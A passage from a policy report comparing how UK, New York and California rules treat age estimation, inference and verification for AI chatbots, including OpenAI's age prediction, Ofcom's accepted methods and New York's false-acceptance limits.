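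Age is easier to estimate in real use in one respect, because a child who talks to a chatbot every day for months reveals far more than the audit's six hints. The audit used no accounts, so it could not test this or OpenAI's age prediction, which works on accounts and only began its wider release on January 20. The audit tested the language model, which reads the conversation and may mention the user's age in a reply. Common Sense Media tested the separate model that assigns the account to an age group. Its results suggest that information does not reliably pass from the language model to the age-group model, even when the user states an age outright. What a provider must do once it has read such a statement is a separate legal question.

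### Estimation or inference?

OpenAI calls its system "age prediction", which isn't one of the three methods in the international standard. Biometric Update classed the system as inference and complained that the industry keeps renaming things while standards bodies are trying to settle the vocabulary. Discord also calls its own model age inference, but that model doesn't use message content, while OpenAI's system uses it for its topic signal.

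The answer depends on the signal. OpenAI's signals fall into different categories on a plain reading of the definitions in the standard and in New York's rules.

| Signal | International standard | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Stated birth date | Self-declaration | Self-declaration |
| Age of the account | Inference | Inference |
| Times and patterns of use | Estimation | Inference |
| Topics of conversation | Estimation | Unclear |

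The model combines all four inputs into one result, and neither set of definitions covers such a mixture. As this report uses the terms, OpenAI's and Character.AI's systems are both mainly inference with some estimation. The appeal is a separate step that uses estimation if the user submits a selfie and verification if they submit a document.

Inferring a user's age requires a verified fact, and the best candidate is the age of the account, which the company's own records prove. But an old account can still belong to a minor. OpenAI has admitted users from the age of 13, with a parent's permission, since March 2023. Even if every user had obeyed that rule, an account opened that spring would show at the end of 2026 only that its owner is at least 16. The records also don't show who is typing, so a younger sister using her brother's account could be mistaken for him.

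Whether a method counts as verification, estimation or inference can decide whether a provider may use it at all. Where the law demands verification, as German law does for hardcore pornography, neither estimation nor inference is enough, however accurate. Where a regulator publishes a list of accepted methods, the provider's system has to be on it, and an entry for facial age estimation would not cover a model that uses usage patterns. If the law accepts inference only from verified information, the part of the result based on chat topics could be challenged. A provider could stop using chat topics, as Discord has done, but it would lose the evidence that best distinguishes a chatbot from other services.

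New York judges age estimation by its results, so a provider has to show its error rates. The state allows higher error rates for older minors, but OpenAI has reported a single rate of 12% for all minors. The rate is probably higher at 17 than at 13, but only OpenAI can know by how much.

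## Does estimation meet the UK's "highly effective" standard?

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires some services to use age assurance that is "highly effective" at correctly determining whether a user is a child, meaning anyone under 18. The Act sets no error rate. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, explained the standard in January 2025 and said a face scan can meet it. Ofcom's list of suitable methods does not include predicting age from account use, although a provider may try to prove that its own system is good enough. The Act does not require most chatbots to check ages, so the standard does not yet apply to them.

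### Four criteria, seven methods and no number

To be highly effective, an age assurance process must meet all four criteria that Ofcom's January 2025 statement, *Age assurance and children's access*, lists. Ofcom's guide for companies, *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024, updated September 2026), defines them. Technical accuracy is how well a method determines ages under laboratory conditions, and robustness is how well it does so in actual use. Reliability means that results are reproducible and come from trustworthy evidence. Fairness means that the method avoids or minimises bias and discriminatory outcomes.

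Ofcom also lists seven methods that it considers capable of meeting the criteria for an age limit of 18. Three draw on official or bank records: matching a photo ID to a live image of the user, asking the user's bank, and using a digital identity service, which verifies a person once and then confirms their age to others. Credit card checks work because UK card holders must be adults. Biometric Update's *Ofcom publishes highly anticipated age assurance statement* explains that the mobile network check looks at whether the network has lifted its block on adult websites for that phone, which suggests that the registered user is over 18. Email-based age estimation infers age from the other services where someone has used the same address. The seventh method is facial age estimation.

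Ofcom uses "inference" more narrowly than this report has so far. Its email-based "estimation" is inference in this report's sense, and so are the credit card and mobile checks. By "age inference", Ofcom means software that judges age from a user's activity on the service itself, and that method is not on the list. Ofcom does not require certainty, since the list includes methods based on a face or an email address, which give only a likely age.

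A separate list of methods that cannot meet the standard includes self-declaration, debit cards (which minors can hold), and terms of service that merely forbid children to join.

Ofcom lists methods that are "capable of" being highly effective, so using a listed method does not by itself meet the standard. Facial age estimation is listed, for example, but NIST measured very different error rates across products. A provider can also use a method that Ofcom has not listed if it can show that the method meets the criteria.

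Companies asked Ofcom for numerical limits during its 2023 and 2024 consultations. Ofcom declined but said that such limits "may play a role" over time, according to Biometric Update's *Start assessments now and consider age assurance robustness*, and its September 2026 guide still contains none. Without them, Ofcom can judge a whole process, including any second check, whereas a fixed limit might fail a decent system over one weak step. But a provider cannot know in advance whether letting through 8% of 17-year-olds is acceptable, or whether mistaking seven times as many girls as boys for adults is fair. A provider that guesses wrong could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

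Privacy law limits the choice further. In March 2026, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said in a joint statement on age assurance that services may process personal data to find out a user's age if the method is necessary, proportionate to the risks and lawful under data protection rules. Ofcom's guide adds that companies must comply with both online safety and data protection law and should not trade one off against the other.

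### What 69 million checks showed

The Act requires Ofcom to report on how age assurance works in practice. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (July 2026) covers 32 services (19 pornography, nine social media and four dating). It has no category for chatbots. The 32 services completed more than 69 million checks between July and December 2025, after the Act's child protection duties took effect, compared with three million in the previous six months. The count excludes software that predicts age in the background, because it re-estimates each user's age so often that including it would distort the total. Ofcom warns that its sample is not representative and that the true UK total is probably much higher.

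More services offered facial age estimation than any other method, with photo ID second. On average, 57.8% of people who completed a check were classed as adults, or as older than the buffer age where the service used one. The rest included both minors and young adults who fell below a buffer, but the figures do not give the number of each.

Many services had left out the safeguards that make estimation work. Five of the social media services checked ages before showing adult content, and all five offered face scans, but four used no buffer. Two of the four dating services had no liveness check, so a child might have got in with a photograph of an adult. In December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds online visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May, before the checks. The December figure is based on only 118 teenagers, and some of the visitors may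 not have been let in. The dating services have since begun to add buffers and liveness checks.

Ofcom learned much less about adults whom the checks wrongly reject. Only six services told Ofcom how many appeals they had upheld, and many offered no appeal.

Cost does not seem to explain the gaps. Ofcom estimates that the median service paid about 6p per check and that none paid more than 30p. At 6p each, second checks for the 224,000 users in the earlier example of a chatbot with a million users would cost about £13,000. Fear of losing users is probably a stronger deterrent, because visits to many pornography sites fell sharply after they introduced checks, while some sites without checks gained visitors.

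### Prediction from behaviour

The other four social media services relied first on prediction models they had built themselves. Users state an age when they join, and the model then continually estimates their age from their activity and account information. If the estimate is uncertain, or the user's behaviour does not fit the stated age, the service asks for a selfie, a document or another check. ChatGPT's system is similar, so these four services are the best guide to how Ofcom would treat an assistant.

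Ofcom asked each service how many users it was protecting as children and compared the answer with its own estimate of how many children used the service, rather than testing the models on people of known age. In some cases the service's number was consistently lower, which suggests that the model had missed many children. The comparison is rough because Ofcom's estimates included people who browse without logging in, while the services mostly counted accounts. Two of the four also told Ofcom that they hide sensitive content from anyone who is logged out. The report doesn't name the services or give their figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large the shortfall was. Ofcom nevertheless concluded that its "serious concerns" were justified, and the same month it opened an investigation into TikTok's age checks (Young, 2026, *Ofcom investigates TikTok over 'serious doubts' its age checks work*).

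An age prediction model needs some history of a user's activity first, so even an accurate one cannot keep children out of a pornography site. Ofcom accepts that prediction could, in theory, help on services that admit children. The provider would have to show that the model detects a significant proportion of child users, how long detection takes, and what protects children in the meantime.

Ofcom also expects services that use prediction to protect every user they have not determined to be an adult, including users who say they are over 18. Under this rule, the ChatGPT accounts that Common Sense Media's testers opened with a false adult age would have started in the minors' version and stayed there until the model's predictions gave good reason to move them.

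The ICO takes a similar view of profiling for age assurance. As Ofcom describes the ICO's position, a service that bars under-13s may use profiling to find those who got past a robust age gate, if it can show the method is necessary, proportionate and effective. It should not use profiling to make up for a weak or missing age gate. ChatGPT bars under-13s, but its only check at sign-up is a birth date that users enter themselves. OpenAI mainly uses age prediction to tell teenagers from adults, which the ICO's position does not directly address. Under that position, though, the company could hardly rely on the same model to keep out under-13s.

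Ofcom concluded that services using this kind of prediction should replace it or add a listed method, unless they have reliable evidence that it is highly effective and complies with data protection law.

### Why only four methods work at 16

In June 2026, the government announced that it would ban under-16s from certain social media services and asked Ofcom which checks could enforce the new limit. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), published on October 29, describes four of the seven methods as "currently capable of being highly effective" at that age (Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks*).

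| Method | At 18 | At 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID matching | Listed | Listed |
| Digital identity services | Listed | Listed |
| Bank checks | Listed | Listed |
| Facial age estimation | Listed | Listed, ideally with a second method |
| Credit card checks | Listed | Dropped |
| Mobile network checks | Listed | Dropped |
| Email-based estimation | Listed | Dropped |
| Prediction from behaviour | Not listed | Not listed as an entry check |
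| Self-declaration | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *UK social media ban* that the three dropped methods can only show that someone is 18. A 17-year-old has no credit card to show, and phone networks have no filter that they lift at 16. Adults may still use these methods on social media. The shorter list was no surprise, because Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's director for online safety, had told the government in June that credit card and email checks would not work at 16.

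Face scans stayed on the list with a warning. Their margin of error is a few years, and Stanciuc reports that Ofcom suggests backing them up with another method. With a limit of 16 and a buffer of, say, four years, even perfect software would send every 16- and 17-year-old to that second check. For the age group the new limit affects most, estimation would add a step without replacing the document check.

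Some teenagers have no photo ID. Stanciuc gives Ofcom's estimate as 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds with photo ID. VPNLab's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026) applies the 94% to everyone aged 16 or over and adds that 150,000 people aged 16 or 17 have neither a passport nor a driving licence. VPNLab's version is more plausible, because 150,000 is about 9% of the UK's roughly 1.6 million 16- and 17-year-olds, while Stanciuc's version implies that only 6% lack photo ID. About 90% of the age group have a bank account, so a bank check will help some of those without photo ID.

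The list of methods for the entry check does not include predicting age from behaviour. VPNLab's article reports that Ofcom sees prediction as a way to find under-16s who have already got past that check. However, Ofcom accepts existing records as evidence that someone is old enough. According to Jackson, some people with existing accounts may not need a check if the service already holds accurate and reliable information about their age. One social media service in the July report treated accounts from before 2012 as a sign of adulthood. This works for a service that has existed for 15 years or more, but ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and its oldest accounts are only four years old.

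Age signals from a phone's operating system or an app store are also missing, as Baker (2026) of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, pointed out on the day of publication. He argued that people who have already proved their age to Apple or Google give away less data by reusing that result than by proving their age again to each app. That is a fair point about privacy, but the signal is only as reliable as the original check. According to VPNLab's article, Ofcom found that app stores mostly rely on the age that users type in. In its guide, Ofcom accepts that app stores and operating systems could help to tell children from adults, but it leaves each service responsible for the result. Ofcom is also investigating whether the device-level checks on Pornhub are good enough, according to *Aylo's device-level age checks may not meet 'highly-effective' bar* (Burt, 2026).

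### Which chatbots the Act covers

The Act's duties apply to three kinds of service, and a chatbot may belong to any of them or to none.

User-to-user services let people create or share content that other users may encounter. Character.AI is one, because its users make characters for others to talk to, and a group chat that includes an assistant would be another. A private conversation between one person and a chatbot does not count, since no other user sees it. The Act requires user-to-user services to use highly effective age assurance only if they allow pornography or content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom's code of practice extends this to services that forbid such content but cannot currently remove it, and to some other kinds of harmful content.

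The Act also covers search services, and its definition of a search engine includes tools that search several websites or databases. An assistant that looks up answers on the web may therefore have duties as a search service. But as Ofcom notes, neither the Act's child protection duties for search services nor the code for them requires highly effective age assurance.

Companies that publish pornography themselves must check every user's age before showing any of it. This duty would apply to a chatbot that generates explicit pictures. But the Act exempts text-only pornography, so the duty does not cover a chatbot that writes erotic roleplay.

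An assistant that only talks to its user, doesn't search the web and doesn't produce explicit images is outside the Act. This gap matters most for conversations about suicide, like those Adam Raine had with ChatGPT. Suicide content is among the material the Act regulates most strictly on social media, but the duty to check ages doesn't cover private conversations about it with a chatbot.

### The government's plans for chatbots

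Parliament has given ministers a way to close part of this gap. Section 214A of the Online Safety Act, added by the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, lets them make regulations requiring providers of specified internet services to keep children below a chosen age away from a whole service or particular features. The term "internet services" covers a chatbot that belongs to none of the three kinds. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.

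*Growing up in the online world*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in June 2026, explains how the government intends to use the power. Chatbots whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships would be closed to under-18s. General assistants would stay open to everyone, but users would have to prove that they are over 18 before using features that enable sexually explicit interaction. More than 90% of the parents who responded to the government's consultation, and 66% of the children, supported a minimum age for chatbots. The government chose the narrower rule partly because children and parents also described benefits, such as help with schoolwork and dyslexia.

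DSIT was still considering how to protect children from harmful mental health advice and from features that foster emotional dependence, and it promised to return to calls for risk-based duties on chatbots. Griffiths expected further changes as ministers considered "age restrictions and safety duties" for chatbots, beyond those Parliament had already made to the regime in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. DSIT scheduled another update for July on matters such as overnight limits for 16- and 17-year-olds and virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide that a user is in the UK. The government decided that month not to restrict VPNs, according to VPNLab's article, so a British teenager may be able to avoid a UK-only age check.

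The restrictions on chatbots are not yet law, although the power in section 214A is. At the end of October, the government still planned to lay its first regulations before Parliament by the end of the year. These concern social media, and the ban is due to start in spring 2027. DSIT intends to lay further regulations by June 2027, presumably including the chatbot rules.

### Would account-based prediction pass today?

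An assistant that relied only on predicting age from accounts would probably fail the highly effective standard if the standard applied to it. The leaked figure that ChatGPT classed 12% of minors as adults is weak support for its technical accuracy, and Common Sense Media's test is evidence against its robustness. Reliability depends on trustworthy evidence, but the model starts from a birth date that nobody has checked. No results by sex or ethnic group are public, so its fairness is unknown. OpenAI may have better unreleased evidence, which Ofcom would have to consider.

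OpenAI's appeals use listed methods, but only people whom the model has already placed in the minors' version have a reason to appeal. A 15-year-old whom the model takes for an adult never reaches the stronger check. OpenAI could solve this by starting everyone in the minors' version until a listed check or very good records showed that they were adults. It would then have to ask a great many adults for a selfie or a document, or leave them with a restricted assistant.

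For now, the Online Safety Act does not require most general AI assistants to find out users' ages, because they ban pornography and hold private conversations. A company that runs one can therefore rely on age prediction alone without breaking a duty under the Act to check ages. Its greater legal risk comes from data protection law, which applies to chatbots whether or not the Act does. The ICO, which enforces that law, doubts that profiling can make up for a weak age gate.

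The government's plan would require a stronger check than age prediction only for sexual features, such as erotic conversation. An assistant could still use prediction to decide who gets break reminders or gentler answers. For sexual features, a face scan with an age buffer might be enough, because Ofcom already lists facial age estimation as a way to check whether users are 18 or over. OpenAI's postponed "Adult Mode" is the kind of feature the rule would cover.

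## Do New York's error limits let a chatbot rely on estimation?

New York lets a chatbot provider rely on estimation if the method makes few enough mistakes. Its new chatbot law bars many chatbot behaviours unless the provider has first used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a minor. From January 25, 2027, the permitted methods will be those in the Attorney General's rules for the SAFE for Kids Act. These rules allow estimation, inference and verification, but limit the share of minors that each method may pass as adults. A face scan with a buffer can meet the limits. The limits look much harder to meet for software that predicts age from account activity.

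### Which chatbots and which behaviours

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on October 28, 2026. The state Assembly had passed it unanimously in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* identifies the signed version as Senate Bill 9051B, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

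New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any "covered AI companion", meaning a generative AI system that people can write or speak to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The system does not have to imitate a relationship, so the bill covers ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. New York's older companion law, in force since November 2025, covers only systems that simulate a sustained human relationship.

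The new law exempts chatbots that a business uses internally. It also exempts those that are used only for customer service, efficiency improvements, or research or technical assistance, provided they cannot respond on other topics. A general assistant does not qualify because it will discuss almost anything. A tutor confined to algebra might qualify, but the exemptions don't mention education. The Business Council, an employers' group that opposed an earlier version of the law, complained about this omission in *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors*.

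The law lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Some concern dangerous content, such as sexually explicit material, replies that promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, and replies that encourage users to keep the conversations secret or avoid professional help. Others concern how the chatbot presents itself. It may not suggest that it is human or has human emotions, mislead minors about its mechanical nature, imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or offer personal opinions or emotional appeals.

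Several items on the list are common assistant behaviors, including flattery, unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and the use of health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The list also covers replies that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails, and any feature simulating companionship that the Attorney General adds by regulation.

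The January version of the bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me" and banned flattery only where the chatbot put it above the user's safety. Lawmakers later dropped the pronoun ban, made the flattery ban unconditional, and removed injured users' right to sue. Only the Attorney General can now enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The Attorney General may also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The maximum penalty under the SAFE for Kids Act is $5,000, according to *New York’s SAFE for Kids Act*, a summary by PRIVO, a company that sells age checks.

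Many of these terms are vague. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, who doubts that anyone can tell "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends". Providers may struggle to judge every reply against such a list. The vagueness also affects age checks, because it makes a user of unknown age a legal risk.

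### The check comes before the features

Section 1801 allows a provider to offer any of these features to a user in New York only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the provider has determined this using a method permitted under the SAFE for Kids Act and its rules. A provider therefore breaks the law if it offers one of these features, such as flattery, to a 40-year-old whose age it has not checked. The duty still applies if the user connects through a virtual private network, because the law depends on the user's physical location.

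A provider can avoid age checks only by withholding the features from everyone in the state. The privacy group EPIC (2025) recommended a similar approach for social media in its comments on the proposed SAFE rules. It wanted platforms to turn the restricted features off by default and check the ages only of users who asked for them. This would work well for a chatbot's long-term memory, which is easy to switch off, but less well for flattery or opinions, which can appear in any reply.

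The chatbot law takes effect 24 days before the SAFE rules. In between, section 1804 requires a "reasonable" age assurance method, which must reasonably guard against circumvention and keep little data. A provider may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method, including at least one that either does not rely on government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to the provider. Estimation passes this interim test easily because the test has no error limits, certificate requirement or appeal process.

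The interim test may last longer than 24 days. It applies "to the extent" that either the SAFE rules or the Attorney General's chatbot rules are not in effect. The Attorney General may write chatbot rules but does not have to, and until they exist a provider could argue that the looser interim test still governs. But that reading would give the reference to SAFE methods in section 1801 almost no effect, so a careful provider would prepare for the error limits.

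### How many minors may a compliant method pass?

Section 1501 of the SAFE for Kids Act, published as New York State Senate's *Prohibition of addictive feeds*, requires the Attorney General to set levels of accuracy that are "commercially reasonable and technically feasible", and to consider costs, industry practice and the effect on users. It doesn't require the most accurate check available. The resulting error limits are strict for young children and loose near 18. Biometric Update quotes them from the final rules, and they match the September 2025 proposal, as described in Rescorla and Cooper's comments for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025).

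Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users under 18 in New York, none of them younger than eight.

| Age | Minors | Highest false acceptance rate | Minors who may pass as adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 13 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 14 to 15 | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |
| 16 | 3,000 | 8% | 240 |
| 17 | 3,000 | 15% | 450 |
| All | 10,000 | | 760 |

*For children aged 0 to 7, the limit is 0.1%.*

A compliant method may therefore pass 7.6% of these minors as adults, and nine in ten of those passed would be 16 or 17. The NYC Health Department called this tiered design promising compared with a single limit. The department's worry about differences between groups still applies, because the limits vary only by age. For example, a method that passed 5% of 17-year-old boys and 25% of 17-year-old girls would comply if the test included equal numbers of each, because the average would be 15%.

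The limits were designed for personalised feeds, where a 17-year-old mistaken for an adult sees videos chosen by an algorithm. The same mistake can now give a 17-year-old access to a chatbot's erotic roleplay or simulated friendship. The Attorney General could set stricter limits for chatbots, since section 1803 allows additional rules.

### Would a face scan or an account model pass?

A face scan needs a buffer because, as Rescorla and Cooper point out, even the best algorithms in NIST's tests had more than a 25% chance of estimating a 17-year-old as 18 or over. The earlier example of a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years shows how large the buffer must be.

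| Age | Limit | Pass at 18 | Pass at 22 | Pass at 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 13 | 1% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 14 to 15 | 2% | 19% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 8% | 31% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| 17 | 15% | 40% | 11% | 6.7% |

*The grouped rows assume equal numbers at each year of age.*

A threshold of 22 meets every limit except the 2% limit for ages 14 and 15, and a threshold of 23 meets them all. The 2% limit, rather than the generous allowance at 17, therefore determines how large the buffer has to be. At a threshold of 23, this estimator would fail 77% of 20-year-olds.

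NIST's measurements support the same conclusion. At a threshold of 25, the algorithm with the median error rate for 17-year-olds was well within New York's limits for ages 16 and 17. But it passed 1.5% of 14-year-olds, so it could meet the 2% limit for ages 14 and 15 combined only if it passed no more than 2.5% of 15-year-olds. The lowest rates NIST measured are far below every limit. A provider that chooses its algorithm carefully can therefore comply through facial estimation, at least with good photographs and users who aren't trying to deceive the software.

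OpenAI's age prediction is in a weaker position. New York accepts inference, but a model that still passed 12% of minors as adults, the leaked figure, would almost certainly fail. Even if every minor on ChatGPT were 16 or 17, it could meet the limits for both ages only if at least 57% of them were 17. ChatGPT also admits 13-year-olds, for whom the limit is 1%.

A second difficulty is that section 1801 requires the check before a user gets the features, but the model needs some account history first. A provider could still use such a model if every new account started in the minors' version.

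Each method must also detect 98% of attempts to get around it, and whether it passes depends heavily on what the testers try. If they make 980 attempts with printed photographs and 20 with a more sophisticated fake video, software that catches every photograph and misses every video scores 98%. The proposed rules called for a mix of attacks weighted towards the most common ones, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Rescorla and Cooper preferred a duty to take appropriate steps against the most common tricks, as Ofcom requires. They warned that a fixed percentage could push companies into collecting precise locations to catch people who hide where they are.

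### When the check gives no answer

The false acceptance limits don't count inconclusive results, so a method could meet them while giving no answer for most minors. The proposed rules therefore added a "total accuracy minimum", which applied the same percentages to false acceptances and inconclusive results combined. Every method had to meet the ordinary limits, and at least one also had to meet the total accuracy minimum. Under the final rules, certifiers must test both, according to Inside Privacy.

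The combined limit matters because inconclusive results can lead a platform to treat a minor as an adult. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, the final rules let a platform presume that a user is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it has no actual knowledge that the user is a minor. PRIVO adds that at least one of those methods must meet the total accuracy minimum. Without that condition, a platform could offer only checks that are usually inconclusive and then treat nearly everyone as an adult.

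It is less clear how to treat an estimate inside the buffer, such as 20 when the threshold is 23. The proposal's examples suggest that the user counts as a minor. Rescorla and Cooper wanted such results to count as inconclusive, so that the figures would show how many adults the buffer turns away. That would reflect the uncertainty better, but it fits badly with the presumption of adulthood. In the bell-curve example, a third of 17-year-olds get an estimate between 18 and 23. If those results were inconclusive and the platform had no other check, all of these users could count as adults by default. Rescorla and Cooper's wording would have required changing the presumption too.

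It is unclear whether the presumption applies to chatbots. Section 1501 creates it only for the SAFE for Kids Act, and the chatbot law refers to the Act's methods and rules without mentioning the presumption. A provider could argue that the presumption is part of the rules. The Attorney General could answer that an inconclusive check has not determined anything.

Adults wrongly classed as minors can appeal without government identification. If all the other methods are inconclusive, a user who refuses to show an ID can go straight to the appeal. PRIVO notes that platforms that accept IDs must also accept foreign ones, and that users must be able to update their status when they turn 18.

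The guarantee of a route without ID is weaker than it sounds. Rescorla and Cooper point out that a company could offer a method that wrongly rejects many adults, then fall back on documents. Under the proposal, a cryptographic proof of age also counted as the alternative to an ID. This protects privacy but may not help someone who has no document to base the proof on. The interim wording is slightly stricter than press reports suggest. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, quotes the governor's office as requiring an option that does not "depend solely" on a government ID. The January bill also had the word "solely", but section 1804 as signed does not. A check that combines an ID with a selfie would therefore not count as the alternative, unless it kept the user anonymous to the provider.

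### Does "actual knowledge" contradict checking everyone?

The law defines a covered minor as a user whom the provider actually knows to be a minor. In a memo on an earlier version, the Business Council argued that this definition contradicts the duty to check every user's age. If the protections depend on knowledge, it argued, a provider that doesn't know a user's age should have no duties to that user, yet the law requires the provider to find out. The memo also raised privacy and constitutional concerns about collecting data from adults. The signed law contains both the definition and the duty to check.

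The wording partly supports the objection. Section 1801 requires the provider to determine that the user is not a "covered minor", and a user of unknown age is never a covered minor. Read literally, the section would let the provider make that determination without checking the user's age.

However, that reading would make the second condition pointless, and it doesn't fit the rest of the law. Section 1804 refers to determining a user's "minor or adult status", and rejecting a user's unsupported claim to be an adult would serve no purpose if ignorance of age were enough. The SAFE for Kids Act also defines a covered minor by actual knowledge, in *N.Y. Gen. Bus. Law § 1500* (2024), but it requires platforms to use an age check before they show a personalised feed. The law firm Fox Rothschild likewise reads the chatbot law as shifting the burden to the provider despite the "actual knowledge"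 wording.

The check protects minors whose age the provider does not know. The knowledge test protects the provider from liability for honest mistakes, but only until the provider learns the user's real age. If a compliant method passes a 17-year-old as an adult, as happens with the 760 minors in the example, the provider has met both conditions and may offer the features. If the provider then learns that the user is 17, the user becomes a covered minor and the features become unlawful.

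The signed law does not define actual knowledge, so it is hard to say when a chatbot provider knows that a user is a minor. In Common Sense Media's test, OpenAI left accounts in the adult version after their users wrote that they were 13. The Attorney General could argue that OpenAI knew, because ChatGPT had used the statement in its replies. OpenAI could answer that no person had seen it, and that people often type false ages into chatbots, for example when they write fiction. The chatbot law also has no grace period, whereas the proposed SAFE rules gave platforms ten business days after gaining actual knowledge to change a user's status and required them to investigate reports that a user was a minor, according to Mondaq's *AGs Fight to Keep Kids Safe*.

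### No limit on wrongly rejected adults

New York's rules require certifiers to measure the false rejection rate but set no limit on it. A method that classed every user as a minor would have a false acceptance rate of zero and so meet all the false acceptance limits. In the proposal, the Attorney General reasoned that companies already want as many adults as possible to get through. Rescorla and Cooper replied that companies also weigh the cost and trouble of running several methods, and may not bother with the adults who are hardest to check.

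The Attorney General's argument is stronger for chatbots than for social media. Because the list of unsafe features is so broad, every conversation with an unchecked adult carries some risk of a $25,000 penalty, and a provider removes that risk by getting the adult through a check. But rejected adults can keep using the assistant in its restricted form, so they may not complain or leave, and the provider may hardly notice them.

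Many adults could be affected. Rescorla and Cooper collected figures for people in their late teens and twenties. One company's email check failed 11% of men aged 18 to 24 and 25% of men aged 25 to 29. In the Australian trial, Yoti's face scan rejected 53% of 18-year-olds and 32% of 20-year-olds, but nobody aged 22 or over. About 15% of Americans aged 18 and 19 had no valid government photo ID in 2020.

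If the three methods' failures were unrelated, about 1% of 18-year-olds would fail all three. The real figure is probably higher, since a young person without an ID may also lack the records that an email check relies on. But a service that offers only the face scan would fail half of 18-year-olds, at least until they appealed. The final rules generally do not require services to offer a choice of methods, beyond an alternative for people who do not want to show an ID. Rescorla and Cooper therefore proposed a limit on the share of users who fail every method offered, but they did not set a number because they thought there was too little evidence to choose one.

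The lack of a test for the whole system can also let more minors through. Suppose the chatbot in the example offers two methods, each exactly at New York's limits, and every minor rejected by one tries the other. If the errors are unrelated, about 1,430 of the 10,000 minors pass as adults, nearly twice the 760 that a single method may let through, yet both methods comply. The Knight-Georgetown Institute made this point in general terms about the final rules and asked future lawmakers to set standards for the combined methods. It also wanted companies to publish their certification reports, which the rules leave with the companies, the certifiers and the Attorney General. Outsiders may therefore never see how many minors a chatbot's checks let through.

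## What do California, Colorado and US federal rules accept?

California lets chatbot providers rely on an unverified birth date that someone entered while setting up a phone or computer. When no such date is available, the state's draft rules accept age estimation that is "reasonably effective". Colorado's draft rules are similar but give the entered date less weight. Neither state sets error limits like New York's, and no federal law requires general assistants to check ages.

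In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by September, of which three were in force and nine take effect in 2027. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*, written for the law firm ZwillGen, that many state chatbot laws protect minors only once the provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. California and Colorado require the provider to find out whether a user is a minor.

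### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which California defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A system need not be designed for companionship, so Eichen and Leong expect the law to cover some general assistants too.

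*SB 1119* (2026), from the tracking service GovBuddy, reproduces Section 21811 in full. The section lets a provider either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. A provider that determines age first uses the age signal that a phone or computer sends and, failing that, the test in SB 976, California's 2024 social media law.

Those protections would annoy many adults. By default, the chatbot may not use earlier conversations in later ones (with some leeway for 16- and 17-year-olds) or send push notifications. A child may use it for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The provider must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in the child, claiming to have emotions or flattering the child excessively.

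A provider that protects everyone may change the default settings only for a user it actually knows to be an adult. An age signal showing that the user is an adult gives the provider that knowledge, but a selfie estimate may not, because it produces only a likely age. Estimation is therefore less useful to a provider that chooses this option.

A provider that bars children must determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it avoids nearly all the other duties. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer harm can sue over missing protections, but they have no separate claim for a poor age check.

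The duty to determine ages starts on January 1, 2027, but the protections do not start until July 1. Adam's Law also repeals the duties that an earlier California law, SB 243, imposed for known minors, including a break reminder every three hours and measures against sexually explicit content. For the first half of 2027, a provider will therefore have to find out which users are children but will owe them little beyond the suicide protocol that covers all users.

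### A user who arrives by app

Suppose a 15-year-old in Los Angeles gets a new phone in August 2027, when all of these duties are in force, and her father sets it up. The Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) requires the operating system provider to ask him for the birth date or age of the phone's main user, and he enters his daughter's birth date. The phone turns it into one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over.

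When the girl downloads a chatbot's app and opens it, the chatbot company must request her age bracket. The phone sends only "13 to 15". The company doesn't need a selfie or an analysis of her messages. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a legislative analysis, describes the signal as a way for developers to comply with other California laws that require age checks.

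Once the company receives the signal, the Act deems it to have actual knowledge of the girl's age range, even if it ignores the signal. The company must treat the signal as the primary indicator of her age unless it has "clear and convincing" information of its own that she is in a different age range.

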